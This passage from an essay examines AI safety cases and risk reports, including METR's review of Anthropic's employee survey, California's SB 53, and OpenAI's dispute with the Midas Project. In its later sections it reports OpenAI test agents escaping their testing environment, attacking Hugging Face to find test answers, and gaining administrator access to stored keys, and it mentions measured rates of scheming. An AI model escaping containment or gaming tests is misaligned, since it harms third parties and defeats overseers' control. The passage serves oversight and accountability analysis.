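The diagram shows what the developer did at each stage, so a reader could easily notice that the developer took no precautions before training. It also accommodates residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Even at a rate of 0.5%, a million similar tasks would produce 5,000 instances of scheming, and a named person would have to decide whether that was tolerable.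 The same person would have to accept the side effects of safeguards, such as training on human preferences, which may make a model safer but also more sycophantic.

Every X in the table is a blank in the original, which the York group presents as an illustration and a basis for later work. Filling in the blanks would not complete the argument. If filtering cut dangerous answers by 90%, from 1,000 a month to 100, a regulator would still not know whether 100 is few enough. The gap between "X% fewer" and "sufficiently controlled" is much like the one between monitoring and "no risk" in the cyber template.

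Most of the evidence is also the kind AI researchers already produce, and the diagram gives two published definitions of deceptive alignment to choose from. The York group has improved the order and coverage of the argument but has not found a new way to measure the danger.

### Abilities that nobody designed

The best defence of testing finished models is that developers do not design a model's abilities the way engineers design an engine. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that AI systems differ fundamentally from the systems engineers invented safety cases for. Engineers write a specification and can work out how each part might fail, whereas developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. No design document can show that a model is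 unable to find software flaws, because nobody designed that ability.

Lee and colleagues add that many AI tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. When a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, so the company's safety case describes a system that no longer exists.

These differences explain why AI researchers rely so heavily on tests, but researchers still need to think about safety earlier in development. For example, a developer can filter its training data and then test whether the filtering worked. Lee and colleagues also concede that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and systems that change in use. Aircraft are less predictable than the contrast with AI suggests; the 737 MAX behaved in ways its pilots did not expect.

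In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published their own method, which they designed to give people writing safety cases more varied building blocks. They classify claims, arguments and evidence, then combine them into reusable patterns for common problems, such as updating a model or judging it when there is no right answer to compare it with. When there is no right answer, a developer might argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This argument has the same weakness as the FDA's comparison of new infusion pumps with old ones, because the old system may itself be unsafe. Lee and colleagues try out their method on a government system for evaluating tenders, which has a much narrower purpose than a frontier model.

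They also propose software to help developers build safety cases, a "validator" for government bodies or accredited reviewers, and a registry of approved cases. Such tools could keep a safety case up to date when the model changes. A validator might confirm that every claim has evidence attached, but someone would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

The AI Security Institute had also acknowledged in 2024 that sketches would have to rely on guesses about future experiments and should not be expected to inspire high confidence. It pointed out that a red team's failure to break a safeguard means little without a further argument that the team was skilled and motivated. The York group's criticisms are therefore rather harsh if they apply to research sketches, but they are much more serious for a company that uses a similar document to justify releasing a model.

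### Should developers argue for safety at all?

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues, much as Leveson did, that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias. He expects this to be worse at AI companies, because they probably wouldn't stop if they couldn't make a good safety case, and they would want the published case to make them look good.

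Greenblatt would rather have companies publish a risk report containing all the important evidence for and against danger. It would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and questions that nobody could answer. It might not state how large the risk is. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review it and comment publicly on anything the company had removed. He thinks this suits a field with so much disagreement, because readers could draw their own conclusions from the evidence.

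Greenblatt also sets out the main argument against his view, which concerns the burden of proof. If the evidence about a new model is thin and inconclusive, a developer that has to prove safety should not release the model, but the release goes ahead if critics have to prove danger instead. The developer also controls much of what anyone can find out. Because Greenblatt asks only for a risk report, he could seem to be giving up the presumption that a system is unsafe.

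Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof. But he doubts that a public complaint about a poor safety case would be enough to stop a company, and he fears that employees would look less hard for signs of danger. He suggests the developer could still write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others could criticise it. One reader of his article replied that renaming the document would do little to change the incentives of the people writing it.

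Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is really criticising bad safety cases, since a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. This answers only part of his objection, because the extra evidence from starting earlier does not give a company a reason to welcome bad news. Confirmation bias seems to have affected the Nimrod's project team too.

Clymer now has mixed views on safety cases, which he gave in an informal survey of researchers. Only he and an anonymous expert answered by email; the other answers came from published work. The anonymous expert thought developers who want to release a potentially unsafe model should have to argue that it is safe enough. Clymer valued safety cases mainly because writing them had clarified his thinking, for example about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. The hospital clinicians had benefited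 in a similar way.

Unlike the institute's researchers, Clymer also thought that developers could already write comprehensive safety cases for at least some risks. But he considered publishing them more trouble than it was worth, and preferred risk reports for the near future. He advised people in the United States to say "risk assessment" instead of "safety case", because Americans associate the latter with slow European regulation. The York engineers might accept the change for a different reason, since they think AI researchers have not yet done enough to call their work safety cases.

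## Anthropic's risk report: one claim followed from a staff survey to "very low" risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has come fairly close to what Greenblatt recommends. It publishes risk reports and has let outside reviewers see some of the evidence behind them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk from all the company's models, including those it ran only internally. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

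The section is about automated research. If a model could do most of the work of scientists and engineers, technology might change faster than companies or governments could manage, especially if the model was improving AI itself. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low". It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, so a reader can trace the claim from the questionnaire to the rating.

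### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic was making an inability argument, but automated tests had become less useful for supporting one. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On a second set, which included scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own projects, it scored 0.613. The set's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher, so the test could no longer rule it out.

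Employees were a sensible alternative because they had used the model in their own work and could notice weaknesses that a test would miss. They reported, for example, that it could not manage an ambiguous task for a week and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic acknowledged the drawback in a note added on 10 February to the web page for its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It wrote that ruling out the ability was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

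### From 16 answers to a risk rating

In the survey, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Eleven people chose it at first, and five gave a different answer.

Anthropic then contacted the five. It wrote in the system card published with the model that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It later told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

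| Stage | The claim | What a reader could no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, after the follow-ups | Fifteen people put the chance below 50%, and one did not answer directly | How far below 50% each person thought it was |
| Survey results in the risk report | None of the 16 believed the model met the threshold | The five original answers, the follow-ups, the missing answer and the word "modest" |
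| The section's judgement of the model | It is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research | How much this judgement depended on the survey |
| Executive summary | The model is "far from" fully automating research, and the risk is "very low" | The survey, and Anthropic's remark that the ability was no longer so easy to rule out |

The most serious loss of information happened at the first step, in the questionnaire. Someone who thought the chance was 2% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%, so nobody could tell their answers apart afterwards. METR pointed out that the answers were compatible with any figure from 0% to 50%.

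Anthropic's summary then made the uncertainty harder to notice by saying that none of the participants "believed" the model met the threshold. A person who gives something a 45% chance doesn't believe it will happen, but hasn't ruled it out. The risk report did mention the 50% cutoff, so an attentive reader could have noticed the uncertainty. An article in SmarterX, which covers AI for businesses, left out the cutoff and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Its readers could easily have been more certain of the result than the participants were, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict.

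The follow-ups may have biased the result too. Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so it would not have asked anyone who had misread the question in the other direction to reconsider. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

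The form contained hints about the expected answer. Its title referred to "ASL 4", a level in Anthropic's safety framework, and employees read in the opening line that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR treated this wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor problems.

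It was more worried about whether employees can judge such things at all. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The same kind of mistake in Anthropic's survey might have made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. The trial is a reason to distrust the survey, but it doesn't show which way the survey erred.

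### From a junior researcher to a catastrophe

The argument is stronger than the survey in one respect. Replacing a whole laboratory is much harder than replacing an entry-level researcher, so a model that cannot replace the researcher almost certainly cannot replace the laboratory. A catastrophe would also require something to go badly wrong afterwards. Someone could therefore think it fairly likely that a model can replace an entry-level researcher and still think the overall risk is small.

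For example, suppose there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, a 10% chance that such a model could automate the rest of the work, and a 1% chance that a catastrophe would follow. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 0.04%. These figures are invented, and Anthropic published none of its own. It wrote that the probabilities were hard to assess and that its staff had not agreed on one.

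METR found two gaps in this part of the argument. Anthropic had considered only full automation, but a model could greatly speed up AI research without it. People might still choose the direction of the research while the model wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results. In the survey, employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, so the typical respondent claimed to get twice as much done. METR's own trial is a reason to doubt such estimates, but they are some evidence about the danger that Anthropic's argument left out.

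The other gap concerned fields besides AI. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning because it assumed models would automate it before other fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with a comparison of how models perform in each field. METR said it had not investigated the point deeply because it lacked expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity.

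### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but not that the evidence in the risk report established this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on that evidence alone.

Evidence from outside the risk report persuaded METR. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had used the model publicly for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have cited those months of use when it released the model, so METR's agreement doesn't show that the company had adequate grounds for its rating in February.

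An uneventful record is useful evidence, but it has the limits that Haddon-Cave described when he criticised the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". In a companion review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR again agreed with the company's rating but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use. Reviewers of a model that a company has not released would lack this reassurance, although the company might already be relying on the model for important work.

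METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but a summary that said only this would mislead by leaving out METR's main criticism. METR made that omission harder by rating each of Anthropic's claims separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. For the claim that the risk was very low, it marked both "Agree" and "Significant issue(s)".

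METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty but does not affect the main conclusion, and "critical" if it probably affects that conclusion. It found no critical issues, but said that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. Someone who only checks the review for critical issues will therefore think better of Anthropic's argument than METR did.

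### Why probability words travel badly

Climate scientists have tried to solve a similar problem by defining their terms. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested how well this works in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave 223 people 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some participants saw the sentences alone, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and some saw a numerical range beside the probability word in each sentence.

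Readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their estimates also varied a good deal, partly according to their views on climate change. Putting the probability range in the sentence brought the estimates closer to the official meaning and to each other, whatever the readers' views.

In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported a larger study, in which 25 samples of people from 24 countries read the sentences in 17 languages. Participants who had the table of definitions still gave probabilities too close to 50%. Putting numbers in the sentences helped again, but some readers' estimates still fell outside the official range.

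These participants were members of the public reading about the climate, so the effect might be smaller or larger among regulators reading about AI. But the panel's readers had definitions to consult. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, so any conclusion in those terms depends partly on impression.

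Anthropic has not always used "low" and "very low" consistently. In the February section on automated research, it first called the risk "low for the time being" and two pages later "very low". In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because it called one risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. The company evidently regards these as different ratings, but a reader cannot tell how much they differ.

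Broad labels can also hide a trend. In its risk report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Without the second half of that phrase, readers comparing the ratings would have thought the risk hadn't changed. Many people might also call the 0.04% in the invented example "very low", but it is 4,000 times the annual limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch of a safety case.

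The word "unlikely" has a similar problem. A 40% chance counts as "unlikely" in Anthropic's survey, but the climate panel would call it "about as likely as not". METR suggested adding the answer "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" to future surveys. This doesn't match the panel's scale either, since the panel's "very unlikely" goes up to 10%. The mismatch does little harm because METR puts the number next to the word, the format that worked best in Budescu's experiments.

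Better wording in the final report would have fixed only part of the problem. Budescu's readers misjudged the number behind a correctly chosen word, but Anthropic had no such number because its questionnaire never collected one. METR therefore also proposed letting employees enter any percentage. Like many of the safety practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study, a company may reasonably worry that a precise figure would look more scientific than it is. A range such as "below 1%" would avoid much of that false precision and still give the reader more information than "very low".

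### External review as an exchange

METR had first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, a pilot in which the company argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the company showed METR all the text it planned to remove from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic also shared with METR a review by an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments.

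METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exchange that followed. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. It then asked for more detail on five subjects. On one of them, Anthropic had first answered that a certain pressure on the model during training was negligible. After METR's request, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

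This is one of the clearest examples in the cases so far of a reader improving a safety argument before publication. Anthropic found the mistake by rechecking its own records, so it does not seem to have been hiding anything. It had reason to recheck them because an outsider needed the answer for a specific purpose. In the Nimrod case, by contrast, QinetiQ signed off the safety case without reading the reports.

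An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The drop of 11 is not an exact count of the problems Anthropic fixed, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic also dealt with points that METR had raised only in conversation. The itemised list gave both sides specific objections to work through. Anthropic could answer these with evidence or a change to the text, which is difficult to do with a general complaint that an argument is unconvincing.

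METR had to trust Anthropic on much of the evidence, including its estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer models, which METR could not directly verify. METR wanted to check for discrepancies by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's official answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with those answers.

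The reviewers and authors also belonged to the same profession. METR's staff run evaluations of AI models, so they could quickly see why a survey whose lowest answer was "under 50%" was a problem. They discussed the evidence with Anthropic's researchers in a shared online channel, which gave them something like the frequent contact that helped Galison's physicists and engineers. A lawyer or civil servant with the same documents might have needed much more explanation.

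For the 2026 review, METR received the survey questions, a summary of the follow-ups and an internal review of the risk report. METR began work on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered two versions of its review on 27 April. It published the review in May. The review did not cover the more capable Mythos Preview.

### The developer's veto

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic could read the review before publication and remove sensitive information, though it removed nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication while the two organisations were still testing the process. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

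A veto can matter even if nobody uses it. Readers of a favourable review cannot be sure that the company would have allowed an unfavourable one, and reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid losing months of work. METR had an important protection because Anthropic let it say publicly, throughout the review, that the work was under way, so people could have asked why if the review had never appeared. METR's published criticism is also severe enough to suggest that Anthropic did not use the threat of a veto to get a flattering verdict.

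METR negotiated better terms for a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Although the companies could decide which private evidence METR might disclose, METR wrote that they had "no editorial control". Under these terms, a company can still keep an embarrassing fact out of the public version, but it can't suppress the reviewer's conclusion.

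### Corrections and the August report

METR wrote two versions of its 2026 review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report. In the second version, it assumed Anthropic would make clear that one employee had never directly answered the main question, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. METR therefore removed one significant and one minor issue, leaving four significant and three minor ones. METR recommends reading the first version, which assesses the risk report as Anthropic originally published it.

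The correction about the missing answer is worth making, partly because a company can be legally liable for misleading statements about risk. But neither change affects the weaknesses that mattered most to METR, and 15 answers of "under 50%" support "very low" about as weakly as 16 would.

On 29 April, two days after METR delivered its review, Anthropic also updated its safety framework to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, request external reviews of risk reports. The trust can also approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers. This addresses one weakness of the earlier arrangement, in which Anthropic agreed the terms directly with its reviewer.

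Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a news story carried by Webull, Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", and was less confident in that rating than before. The company explained that its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

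Anthropic measured progress towards automated research in a new way, by testing how often a model could find the underlying cause of problems that its staff had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that an internal model called Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Readers can follow this score from one report to the next, which they could not do with the February survey. The 85% is still the company's judgement, as the 0.6 threshold was for the earlier test.

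The comparison with February is also difficult because the survey had asked about replacing one entry-level researcher, whereas in August Anthropic argued that its models could not replace all its research scientists and engineers. Mowshowitz notes that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers now thought a model might fully replace junior employees within several months. In February, Anthropic had relied on employees rejecting almost exactly this possibility. A reader told only that the models were below the threshold in both reports would miss this change.

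Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There can be good reasons to make a threshold more precise, but anyone who uses thresholds to follow a risk over time needs to know that the wording has changed.

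Nobody outside the company had formally reviewed the August report when it came out, because the trust had not used its new power to ask for a review. Mowshowitz thought the trust should ask for one next time. He also praised Anthropic for disclosing much alarming information it could have withheld. An outside review would have been especially useful for Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to release the model, so reviewers would have lacked the months of public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6.

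### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. They explain that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, although many researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves".

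On 3 December, the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January deadlines for standards on internal controls and for reviews by company boards. The companies could therefore hire auditors before settling the standards those auditors may have to apply.

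An accountant's audit usually checks a company's records against an established standard. METR's reviewers asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and they had no established standard for how much evidence "very low" requires. An auditor who only checked Anthropic's procedure in February might have noticed the missing answer but could have approved the rest, because the company had carried out its survey, followed up the unexpected replies and written down the results. METR found the larger problem by asking whether "under 50%" was a good enough answer.

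The auditors' terms will also determine what others can learn from their work. METR could ask follow-up questions, and it published its disagreements one by one. If the new auditors report only to the companies' boards, regulators and the public may learn only that a model has passed its audit.

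## OpenAI's safety framework read as law in California

The White House accord is voluntary, but California can take a developer to court over its safety documents. Since January 2026, large AI companies have had to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy, but lawyers now read it to find out what the company is obliged to do.

### What the statute requires

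The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states. The act's main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

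The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, when it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. Legislators left the substance of each approach to the developer, so the more a company promises in its framework, the more it has to comply with.

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new model. It can do this in a system card, so researchers who write system cards may now be writing a document the state requires.

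*California SB 53* (2025) bars developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making one about their compliance with their own frameworks. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A false statement about smaller harms could therefore fall outside the first rule.

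A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not exempt. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators added this exemption while amending the bill and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

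The exemption applies to statements but not to the duty to comply with the framework. If a company sincerely and reasonably misreads its framework, leaves out a safeguard and announces that it has complied, it has a defence for the announcement, but it may still have broken the law by leaving out the safeguard.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating for models that could make serious cyberattacks much easier. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but was taking a precautionary approach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more definite, saying the model was the first to hit the High category, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

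The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework and therefore SB 53. According to Nolan, the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

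OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card.

| Question | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model High in cybersecurity? | Yes, because OpenAI rated it High | OpenAI treated it as High |
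| Is that enough to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour? | Yes | No, the model must also have long-range autonomy |
| Does it have long-range autonomy? | OpenAI cannot prove that it doesn't | Indirect tests and internal experts found that it doesn't |
| What should OpenAI have done about unclear wording? | Clarified it before the release | Explained it in the system card |

OpenAI's rule makes some sense as a safety policy. A misaligned model that can break into computers is more dangerous if it can also pursue a plan for days without help. But a lawyer would ask whether OpenAI had written this rule into its framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

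Calling the wording ambiguous could help OpenAI argue in court that its reading was reasonable, which matters for the good-faith exemption, but it also concedes that other readers could reasonably expect the safeguards. Courts sometimes interpret unclear contract wording against whoever wrote it. However, a safety framework is not an ordinary contract, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule.

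California law requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty applied to OpenAI if the clarification in its system card added a condition to the framework, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. It relied on "proxy evaluations" (tests of related abilities) and the judgement of internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

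OpenAI therefore assumed that the model might have dangerous cybersecurity abilities because it lacked definitive evidence. It also had no definitive test of autonomy, but there it accepted indirect evidence that the model was not autonomous enough to matter. This difference in treatment could be justified if the evidence about autonomy was much stronger. But the judgement about autonomy removed the need for safeguards that, on the Midas Project's reading, the cybersecurity rating had triggered.

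The choice of reading also affects what the state would have to prove. In a civil case, it would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that OpenAI had not complied. On the Midas Project's reading, it could rely on OpenAI's own rating and the missing safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, it would also have to prove that the model had an ability that the company said nobody could yet test for definitively. A safety engineer would instead put the burden on the developer to provide evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary.

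### How a cautious label becomes an admission

To a researcher, treating a model as High can mean just that the company has not ruled out the danger. Suppose a company has ten models, each with a 20% chance of really being High. A cautious company will label all ten High, although it expects only two to deserve the label. Someone who reads the labels without the explanation will think all ten models are dangerous.

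A less careful company with the same models might wait for definitive evidence and rate none of them High. If its framework allowed this, it would not have to add extra safeguards, and a lawyer would have no High ratings to quote. The careful company would have more obligations and more evidence against it.

OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving precautionary ratings their own name and stating which safeguards they trigger. If it wanted precautionary and confirmed ratings to have the same consequences, it could say so. Readers would then know how sure the company was and what it had promised to do.

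Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models were undergoing cybersecurity tests when they broke out of the testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's figures, the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a test.

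Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that neither company's customers were affected.

The attack does not settle the February dispute, because it involved experimental models during testing and the Midas Project had complained about a released model. But the agents got round controls meant to contain them, which is the kind of behaviour the disputed safeguards address. This makes the Midas Project's concern look better founded, even if OpenAI was right about what its framework required.

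The framework's "Critical" threshold matters more for July. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI committed to safeguards before deploying a model rated "High", and also during development for a model rated "Critical". What OpenAI had promised to do while testing experimental models could therefore depend on whether they had reached Critical.

The attack alone does not establish whether OpenAI's models should be rated Critical. The 2025 definition of Critical covers a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A prosecutor could point out that hundreds of agents had broken into another company. OpenAI could answer that one successful attack does not show that its models could do the same to many well-defended systems. Engineers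 and lawyers would need to agree on what counts as "well-defended" before they could use the attack as evidence for a Critical rating.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but defines them narrowly. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The category for losing control of a model, for example, covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. A separate category, with its own conditions, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

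A safety engineer would want to know about every escape from a testing environment, because a harmless escape may have the same cause as a harmful one. A company lawyer applying the definition could conclude that many escapes don't have to be reported.

### What the Attorney General alleges

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes three kinds of assurance that he considers misleading.

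| What OpenAI told the public, according to Bonta | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products | It deliberately left out or removed protections while training models and experimenting with them |
| It monitored its models closely | It missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
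| It tested models in environments secure enough to contain them | Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked another company |

He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. These are allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law that allows the state to sue over a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite SB 53, but a violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the first law, so SB 53 could still become relevant to such a case.

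The Unfair Competition Law has advantages for a prosecutor. It is not limited to catastrophic risk, and it does not contain SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. To show that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the state only has to prove that it was likely to deceive the public, not that anyone meant to deceive.

This removes the main obstacle in the criminal case against Boeing's former chief technical pilot. OpenAI could still be liable if its researchers wrongly believed that the testing environment was secure and their colleagues repeated this to the public in good faith.

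Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, less than the penalty per violation under SB 53. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted one violation by each defendant for every user given a misleading assurance, and there were a million such users, they would come to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Court orders controlling how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the penalties.

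### OpenAI's records as evidence

Bonta's nuisance claim concerns the testing itself, so OpenAI could face liability even if everything it told the public was accurate. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to test "models it knew to be dangerous". To support this, he points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he quotes a warning from current and former employees that humans could soon irreversibly lose control of AI.

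Researchers publish such warnings so that people will take precautions, but in a lawsuit the same warnings help show that the company understood the danger and went ahead anyway. A High rating could also help show this, especially if nobody explains that it was precautionary.

The number of incidents has also meant different things to different readers. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state claims that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the known cases, which involved the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In another case, agents gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its passwords and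 keys.

An engineer may see a long list of incidents as partly a sign that a company is looking for them. A company that monitored its tests less closely might have found only 20. Bonta presents the figure of 80 as evidence of repeated failure and the difference of more than 50 as evidence of secrecy. Judging either claim requires knowing how OpenAI defined a loss of control, how serious each case was, and when the company found it.

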